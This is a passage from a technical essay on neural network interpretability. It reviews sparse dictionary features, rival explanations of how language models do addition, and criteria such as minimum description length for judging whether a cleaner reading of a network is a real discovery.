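This reversal was already incomplete by the conditions set out at the start. The new list is eight times as long as the list of neurons, and it is simpler only because each entry has a shorter description and few are active at once. It is also less accurate, since replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5 per cent with the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

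### Features that split and absorb one another

In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three such features, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called feature splitting. Of the three, one responded most to letters, one responded most to digits, and one responded to strings that decode into readable text. These distinctions are real, and nobody had thought to look for them. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise.

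But the loss can also cause splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that used points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so only two true features existed. For penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower total loss than the best two-feature dictionary. So finding more detailed features in a larger dictionary isn't enough to show that the network makes the same distinctions.

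The penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. Suppose one feature marks words that begin with S and another marks the word "short", with perpendicular directions s and t of length 1. The activation for "short" is s + t. A dictionary with the directions s and t reconstructs it exactly with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with s and (s + t)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single feature at a strength of 1.41, so its loss is lower. In this second dictionary, the S feature is inactive on "short" because the feature for "short" has absorbed the information about the first letter.

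Chanin and colleagues found an example of absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A feature that detected most words beginning with S was inactive on "short". When they switched off the feature for "short", the score of the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. No other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the size of the dictionary, though they depend on thresholds the researchers chose and cover only first letters.

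One response is to train a nested dictionary, called a Matryoshka dictionary, whose first features must work without the rest. In SAEBench, a set of eight tests applied to more than 200 dictionaries, larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design except this one. However, the nesting imposes a hierarchy on the features and doesn't show that the network has the same one.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

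If a dictionary's features were a network's basic units, a larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one lacked. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a test of this by Leask and colleagues (2025). They took features from a large dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error by about 10 per cent, so it had lacked some information.

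Many of the larger dictionary's features also seemed to be combinations of others. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 directions of its own, using about four at a time, it explained 55 per cent of their variance. They tested only the feature directions, not whether GPT-2 uses the second autoencoder's directions.

Dictionaries of the same size match more closely. When two small ones were trained from different random starting weights, 94 per cent of the features in the first had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns. As a group, they occupy subspaces that do reappear, so the information they carry can be consistent across training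 runs even where their individual directions are arbitrary.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained dictionaries with 3,200 features. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found close matches for only three of the directions. A third design found 99.9 per cent of them under the same conditions, so the result depends heavily on the design. Researchers studying a real network can't run this check because they don't know the true directions.

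Dictionaries leave a large part of a real model's computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with 10 million features and traced how the input influenced the output. About 39 per cent of the influence passed through unexplained error. Anthropic researchers made similar graphs of influence for Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

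This remainder is partly systematic. Engels and colleagues (2025) could predict 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its size from the activation itself, and larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Marks and colleagues found that removing the remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model they studied.

### Features in untrained networks

A dictionary might look interpretable because of patterns in the text, even if the network has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. Many features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", so they were easy to describe. The team could not make much sense of the others.

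Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Othello and chess networks. They checked how well individual features detected known facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and how well the features together could reconstruct the board. A score of 1 is perfect:

| | Chess: single facts | Chess: whole board | Othello: single facts | Othello: whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
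| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries clearly captured something the networks had learned. Their features typically described the board relative to the player to move, although nobody had given them that labelling. But the dictionaries missed much of the information that linear probes could recover.

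The results for language models are less reassuring. On one SAEBench test, dictionaries scored higher on an untrained network than on a trained one. SAEBench warns against reading much into this, because the score is relative to probes that were already less accurate on the untrained network.

Randomising the dictionary instead of the network poses a stronger challenge. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping some of the dictionaries' weights random or close to their starting values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. Some of the features' advantage over neurons may therefore come from having a large, sparse dictionary rather than from having the right directions.

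These dictionaries were not fully random, though, because their other parts were still trained. And in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with random directions was markedly worse than a trained one at controlling how the model chooses between two names. The learned directions matter for some purposes, but a high interpretability score is weak evidence that they do.

### Results on practical tasks

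Dictionaries have also done poorly against simpler methods. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared them with prompting, further training, probes and differences between average activations, and found dictionaries uncompetitive for steering models and detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on dictionary features under four difficult conditions, which were little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average in all four, though dictionaries did better on some datasets.

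These comparisons matter to anyone choosing a tool, but they don't show whether a feature is real. They also favour methods that use labels. A dictionary is most useful when researchers don't know which labels to try, as with Haiku's line breaks, where they used the features to find the right quantities.

### The dispute over the right unit

Defenders of superposition can accept nearly all of these findings. The absorption example used two perpendicular features, so it shows a fault in the training method and not in the idea that features share neurons. But this defence makes the idea harder to test, because a poor dictionary then no longer counts as evidence against it.

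Researchers who still use features acknowledge another problem, which is that a network can contain connections it has no use for. In the colour example, a later neuron that reads red also receives −1/2 from green, even if that connection isn't useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general. Their team began to explain one prompt at a time mainly to avoid them.

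The change from neurons to features is therefore only a partial reversal. Neurons are a poor general unit of analysis for language models, although almost half the neurons in one layer of the Othello network followed short rules. Dictionary features are easier to describe, but they depend on the size and design of the dictionary and leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

Researchers have proposed several other units, including whole subspaces and, for some quantities, curves. A 2026 report by Gurnee and others defines directions by their effect on the tokens a model produces. The part of a concept's activation along a few of these directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. *Feature Superposition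 in Neural Networks* found no independent replication of this result, and the models are not public. Other researchers divide up the weights instead of the activations, but they have tested this only on toy networks and one model with about 100 million weights.

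## Arithmetic in language models: a dispute still open

Whether researchers study neurons or directions also affects how they explain a single skill, such as addition. Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without the special training that the modular addition networks had. Researchers who examined individual neurons found thousands of small rules, while those who studied the shape of the number representations in the residual stream found something close to one rotation. Both groups studied the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and neither account has replaced the other.

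### Thousands of neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. Most of their results are for Llama3-8B, which got 97 per cent of the additions right.

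To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from a prompt with a different answer, and checked whether the probabilities shifted towards that answer. For addition, they needed only six attention heads besides the MLP layers. The most general of these heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" token, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer.

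The team then repeated the test on individual neurons. They kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5 per cent of each layer, and fixed the others at their average activations. The right answer's score stayed close to the highest score.

Many plots of a neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt showed a pattern that a person could name. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers, including 158 for 226 − 68. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the result has a 6 in the tens place. The neurons' small contributions add up to produce the answer, and no single neuron determines it.

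To match neurons to rules automatically, Nikankin and colleagues listed the k prompts that each rule covers and the k prompts with the strongest response from the neuron. They then calculated

score = (number of prompts on both lists) / k

and counted 0.6 or more as a match. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. The team had no independent record of correct matches, so they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false ones by hand.

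Accuracy was 95 per cent before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that rule covers, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

The labels therefore identify neurons that matter for particular sums. However, the test with 3,200 neurons used their real activations, so it shows where the computation happens but not whether the rules fully describe it. Singh and colleagues replaced neurons in the Othello network with the outputs of their rules, but Nikankin and colleagues did not do this. The number of matching rules also does not explain the model's mistakes. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, though together the neurons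 raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the prompts it got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

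with the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model's activations, that gives each of the nine entries its own direction. As a increases, the first entry moves along a line while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix.

To add two numbers, the model would have to add their angles on every circle, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, this gives:

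| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles protect against noise. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 36 degrees apart on the one with period 10. The line helps tell 14 from 114, which have the same angle on every circle.

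Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997. For sums under 100, adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed the first number in a prompt, then replaced its activation with a fitted version of the original number's activation. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer, and these are the results at the best layer for each method:

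| Replacement activation | Increase in the original answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86 per cent of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula's flexibility alone. Erasing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as erasing the whole activation.

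The account of the computation is less complete. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons as combinations of lines and waves in a, b and a + b. They then replaced the real inputs with these formulas, and the neurons kept about 75 per cent of their performance. This replacement makes the test stricter than the one Nikankin and colleagues applied to their rules.

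Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation that turns two helices into one. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, and they think that model probably uses a modified algorithm. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J's number codes probably have structure that the helix misses.

### A circle for each digit

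Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to read a number's size from a model's activations. The predictions correlated well with the true values but were rarely exact. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected that the probes were trained to predict the wrong thing, because models' wrong answers tend to be close to the right answer in their digits rather than in size. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, but a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

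They trained a separate probe for each digit d, with the target

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

Together, the digit probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time. A digit probe has to distinguish only ten positions, so a model may still encode the exact number even when a magnitude probe fails to recover it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that linear probes did poorly on three-digit sums, while other probes accurately recovered the model's output in the deeper layers.

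The interventions were less convincing. Levy and Geva reversed the part of the activation along one digit's circle, which should shift that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. When they had Llama 3 8B add zero to the edited number, the output was exactly as intended in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and close in about half. A similar edit along a straight direction worked less than 1 per cent of the time. They suggest that the model also represents numbers in other ways, or had already moved some of the information before the edit.

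The digit circles differ slightly from the helix. The helix's circle with period 10 corresponds to the units digit, but its circle with period 100 places 39 and 40 next to each other, although their tens digits differ. A probe for the tens digit might not distinguish the two structures. On the circle with period 100, a number with tens digit t and units digit u sits at 36t + 3.6u degrees. If the probe turns the circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's position at 36t, and the probe misreads only numbers more than 18 degrees from that position. It could therefore succeed on a smooth circle, though noise would then cause most of its mistakes near numbers such as 39 and 40.

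Learning to add doesn't always produce circles in a model's number embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a circular probe read the last digit from these embeddings with 84 per cent accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11 per cent, about chance level, in one trained on three-digit addition.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which produces feature graphs like the one for line breaks, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. On one path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

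The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add.

This account has features like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, but it divides the calculation much as the helix does, where the line and the longest circle give the approximate size and the shorter circles give the last digit. It doesn't settle which description is more basic, because the method returns separate features, and in Haiku's character counts such features turned out to mark stretches of a smooth curve.

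### Whether the accounts conflict

The same neuron can follow a rule and take part in a rotation. Suppose a neuron adds two waves with period 10:

cos(36°(a − 6)) + cos(36°(b − 9)).

For 36 + 59 the total is 2, and it drops to 1.81 if either last digit changes by one. A neuron that subtracts 1.9 before its ReLU would therefore respond only when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and a researcher would record a rule about last digits. A hundred such neurons, one for each pair of last digits, would form a lookup table. If each one raised the scores of answers with the correct last digit, together they would also add the angles on the circle with period 10.

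Rules about ranges could arise in a similar way from the line and the circle with period 100. Yip and colleagues had already shown how a large group of neurons with different peaks can jointly double an angle in the modular addition networks. A similar mechanism could supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, but nobody has shown this in GPT-J.

Not every rule fits the helix, though. Nikankin and colleagues' list includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, and excludes divisors that no neuron matched. None of the helix's four periods corresponds to these remainders. One of their example neurons responds to subtractions whose results are divisible by 8. The list covers four operations, so some of these rules may play no part in addition. But the wave formulas lose about a quarter of the neurons' performance, and rules of this kind could account for some of that loss.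 Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

The helix also describes the neurons less neatly than it describes how numbers are stored. The formula for one neuron's input has 27 adjustable numbers, which are three slopes and the strength and phase of each of twelve waves. That makes about 124,000 numbers for 4,587 neurons, while a rule needs only a type and a few settings. The description in terms of rotation would be clearly shorter if one formula linked the neurons' phases, as it does in modular addition.

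Differences between the experiments make the accounts harder to compare. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers below 100 and an instruction to output only a number. It got 23 per cent right in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. The most detailed evidence for the rules comes from Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some of its neurons have patterns unlike any they found in GPT-J. The two groups may have partly described different algorithms.

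### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison would test both accounts on the same model, sums and neurons. Researchers would replace each neuron's activation with the output of its rule, then with the output of its wave formula, and measure the model's accuracy on sums not used for fitting. Both versions should have the same number of adjustable constants. If the waves preserved accuracy and adding the other rules didn't improve it, the neurons would be parts of a rotation. If the model got some sums right only with rules that the waves can't express, the rotation would describe only part of the mechanism.

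Researchers could also give the model a number that has no token by setting the activation to helix(36.5) and asking it to add 59. If the model adds by smooth rotation, 95 and 96 should get similar scores, and the same should hold for other pairs of numbers. Unrelated rules would probably give less regular results.

Work from 2026 has mostly extended one account or the other. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorts neurons in three Llama models into the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues defined. It reports that a neuron usually keeps the same type whether the problem appears in symbols, words or code. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* extends the other account by describing how Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February, using numbers stored on circles. According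 to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model uses the same base-10 mechanism for weekdays and hours. We would expect this kind of reuse under either account, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, took the geometric approach to longer sums. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that its last-layer activations cluster by output digit, and within each cluster by the amount carried from the right. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity

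Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. When Φ is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can change the carry, which would explain why the model's answers are often off by one in a single digit. This gives the geometric account a specific prediction about errors, but it doesn't show whether the neurons that produce the estimate follow a common formula or a collection of separate rules.

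## What changed in each case, and how to tell a discovery from a relabelling

| Case | Messy reading | What changed | Deciding evidence | What stayed untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | A nonlinear code | Target variable: mine and theirs instead of black and white | A linear probe matched the nonlinear one, and adding one direction edited the board | How the network computes the board, and shortcuts late in the game |
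| Modular addition, Clock and Pizza | Two algorithms | Level of abstraction: one formula with adjustable phases | The released Clock network has a disc where a Clock would have a circle | Ordinary attention still makes a measurable difference |
| Modular addition, hidden layer | A layer known only from its outputs | Level of abstraction: neurons as samples of an integral | The layer's output is within a few per cent of the integral | Loose guarantees, uneven phases and extra waves |
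| Character counts | Many separate features | Geometry: one curve | A single rotation describes how a head compares count and width | How the heads build the count |
| Truth probes | Probes that failed on negated sentences | Target variable: truth, and truth ignoring the "not" | Two directions predicted the scores on new topics, including the reversals | Harder questions, lies and weak interventions |
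| Neurons that respond to unrelated things | A list of mixtures | Unit: directions instead of neurons | Features were easier to explain, even for a rater who didn't know which were which | Features depend on the dictionary and leave a large remainder |
| Arithmetic in language models | Thousands of small rules | Geometry: numbers on a helix (proposed) | None yet | Rules that the helix can't express |

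Later work contradicted the first account most clearly for the Othello board and the supposed Clock network. Experiments could settle these disputes because the two accounts predicted different results. For the hidden layer and the character counts, the first account was correct but long. If two accounts predict the same outputs, an experiment on the outputs can't distinguish them, and the case for the newer one depends on whether it is shorter.

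Some researchers changed the unit of explanation, for example from neurons to features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating any such unit as a hypothesis and checking the levels above and below it. In their example from neuroscience, researchers could still decode a task's variables from the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective. A study of single neurons could easily have missed that information.

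A new target variable needs a different check, because the labels come from the researcher and not from the network.

### Choosing convenient labels

A sceptic could object that researchers can always get a clean result by picking the right labels. If a linear probe fails on one target, they can try others until it succeeds, then claim that the code is linear.

Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using a gravity example that Wattenberg contributed. In the example, a neuron linearly encodes squared distance but not distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

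In this example, the choice between distance and squared distance matters little, because each distance has exactly one square and both labels carry the same information on different scales. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe explains 94 per cent of the variation in distance and all the variation in its square. Interventions give some reason to prefer the square. Adding 3 to the neuron's activation raises the squared distance by 3 from any starting point, but it changes a distance of 1 to 2 and a distance of 4 to only 4.36.

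Researchers can label an Othello disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, and they can test which labelling is right because the two predict different patterns in the activations. If the network stores colour, a black disc should produce similar activations on both players' turns. If it stores ownership, a black disc on black's turn should produce activations similar to those for a white disc on white's turn.

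The researchers also had a reason to try these labels. Nanda had found the pattern in individual neurons before he trained the new probe, so he wasn't just trying labels until one worked.

### Decoders that can fit anything

A researcher can also get a clean result by keeping the labels and making the decoder more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves how far this can go in causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if both respond the same way to matching interventions.

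Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable v. The researcher chooses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, and reserves some entries of that list for v. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and builds a mixed activation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(entries for v from φ(h_source), other entries from φ(h_base)).

The remaining layers run on h′. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

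The theorem states that, under five assumptions, some φ gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for its task:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
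- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because every input has its own activation, so φ can rewrite each activation as a pair, the value of v and everything else about the input. Swapping v often creates a pair that no real input produces. The real inputs don't determine which activation this pair stands for, so φ can assign it one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The match comes from φ and needn't reflect any step in the network.

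In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps could match algorithms even to networks that hadn't learned the task. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy for two of the three algorithms they tested dropped in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. With nonlinear maps, that pattern disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy, whereas random guessing would get about 50 per cent.

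They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched this variable perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

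The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from a limited number of examples. When the test sentences used names absent from training, the learned map failed. One of the algorithms for the vector task stayed near 50 per cent even with nonlinear maps, which the researchers attribute to maps that were too small. Some of the theorem's assumptions can also fail in real networks.

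Unrestricted maps can find an algorithm that isn't there, but linear maps may miss nonlinear codes. Researchers disagree about how much linear maps miss. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence of nonlinear codes, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the helix. But according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. The disagreement is again partly about labels, because the helix is a nonlinear code for a number but a linear code for the sines and cosines that describe the number's position on each circle.

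Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the risk. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the model controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We can write an activation as (gender, number), where gender is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and number is negative for a singular verb. "The man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5).

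Now suppose the map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as one feature. Replacing the man's value along it with the woman's adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The researchers call this a parasite feature. They report finding such features with linear maps in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

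### Five tests for a cleaner reading

A cleaner reading should use a simpler decoder than the messy reading did and be at least as accurate. A simpler decoder can do less of the computation itself.

Simple interventions should also have the predicted effect. It helps if researchers choose the directions without looking at the network's output. The maps in *Parasite Features* learn from the output, so training can reward them for including a direction that controls it. The Othello probes learned only from board labels, so their training did not reward this. Hu and colleagues also recommend predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

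Researchers should be able to use the reading to predict a result before they see it, because it is much easier to choose labels that fit known results than ones that fit results nobody has seen yet.

The reading should also fail on an untrained network, the same baseline that researchers use for probes.

Finally, the whole description should be shorter, even counting the rule for converting the new labels back into the old ones. This test answers the objection about convenient labels most directly, but it requires a way to measure length.

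### Measuring the length of a description

Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) gives a full account of the principle, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies it to probes.

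Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations h₁, …, h_n, while only the sender has the labels y₁, …, y_n. The sender transmits a probe with weights θ, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The total number of bits is

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i),

where L(θ) is the cost of the weights and p_θ(y_i | h_i) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 1/3 costs 1.58 bits. A complicated probe therefore has to save enough bits on the labels to pay for its weights.

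An alternative, the online code, avoids putting a price on the weights. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_j(labels in block j + 1 | their activations),

where p_j is the probe trained on the first j blocks. A probe that needs many examples does badly here, because the early blocks are expensive.

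Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model, with probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. The probe on the model's word embeddings was right 93.7 per cent of the time for parts of speech and 96.3 per cent for random tags, so judged by accuracy, the embeddings seemed to encode the random tags better. But with the first code, the part-of-speech tags required 163,000 bits and the random ones 267,000. The online code gave a similar result.

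These codes compare probes for one set of labels. To compare two labellings fairly, both descriptions must allow the receiver to recover the same thing. If z is the new label, the total becomes

L = L(rule) + L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(z_i | h_i),

where L(rule) is the cost of converting z back into y.

### The Othello labels in bits

A linear probe has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights for either labelling of the Othello board, so the weights take about the same number of bits to describe in both cases. The difference comes from the errors and the conversion rule, which we can estimate from the published accuracies.

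In Garg's sample, about 54 per cent of the squares hold a disc, or 35 squares per position. A linear probe for black and white barely distinguishes the colours, so the sender still needs almost one bit for each disc, or nearly 35 bits per position. With a probe for mine and theirs that is right 99.6 per cent of the time, the sender needs about 3 bits for the whole board, if the probe is equally confident about every square. The receiver must also know whose turn it is, which takes at most one more bit, so the total is about 4 bits instead of 35.

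The relabelling takes so little extra information because one turn sign works for all 64 squares. Even if the receiver had to read the turn from the activation, another linear probe would add only about 512 weights.

An arbitrary relabelling would save no bits. If the sender could swap the colour of any disc whenever this helped the linear probe, the receiver would need one bit per disc to undo the swaps, which is as many as sending the colours directly would take.

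A nonlinear probe for black and white also makes few errors, but with 128 hidden neurons per square it would have about 4.2 million weights. We could build a much smaller one that combines mine or theirs with whose turn it is, but that would be the clean reading with the conversion moved into the decoder. The larger probe would probably also score worse under the online code, since its accuracy fell much further than the linear probe's when Garg trained both on less data.

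The Othello reading also does well on the other four tests. It passes on accuracy and interventions, and Olah's prediction about the original probe counts as an advance prediction. On a network with random weights, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues was right only 34 to 37 per cent of the time. This is strangely low, since always choosing the most common state of each square at each move would be right 61.8 per cent of the time. Both figures are far below the 99.6 per cent the probe reached on the trained network.

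### How the other cases do

No other case has passed all five tests. In this table, "open" means that there is no clear result:

| Cleaner reading | Accurate with a simpler account | Simple interventions | Advance prediction | Fails on untrained networks | Shorter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for Clock and Pizza | Mostly | Mostly | Mixed | Open | Yes, for the first layer |
| Hidden layer as an integral | Nearly | Yes | Open | Open | Yes |
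| Character counts on a curve | About equal | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes, for comparing count and width |
| Two truth directions | On simple facts | Weak | Partly | Open | Partly |
| Features instead of neurons | No | Mixed | Partly | Mixed | No |
| Arithmetic on a helix | Not yet | Yes, for stored numbers | Open | Open | Open |

Of these cases, the character-count explanation has the best record of correct predictions. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would need others to produce the curve in its output. The characters @@, which they had expected to disrupt line breaks, also misled Haiku when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, regardless of the order of the answer options.

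For modular addition, McCracken and colleagues correctly predicted how the number of frequencies would grow, but they were often wrong to expect the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem. The results of the experiment that replaced the ReLU fit the integral, but the experiment didn't test a prediction made in advance.

In the truth case, the two-direction formula fits the layers where the probes' true/false classifications flip, but the interventions by Ying and colleagues are much less convincing.

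Dictionary features fail the length test if we count the entries in the dictionary. They could still pass if we used a code that is shorter when fewer features are active at once, but we would also have to count the reconstruction error against them.

Parasite features are a particular concern for arithmetic because two-digit addition is one of the tasks where researchers found them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is less exposed to this problem than a map trained on the output, because they fitted it to the activations alone and then tested whether it could replace them. However, their wave formulas describe the neurons only approximately and aren't clearly shorter than a list of rules.

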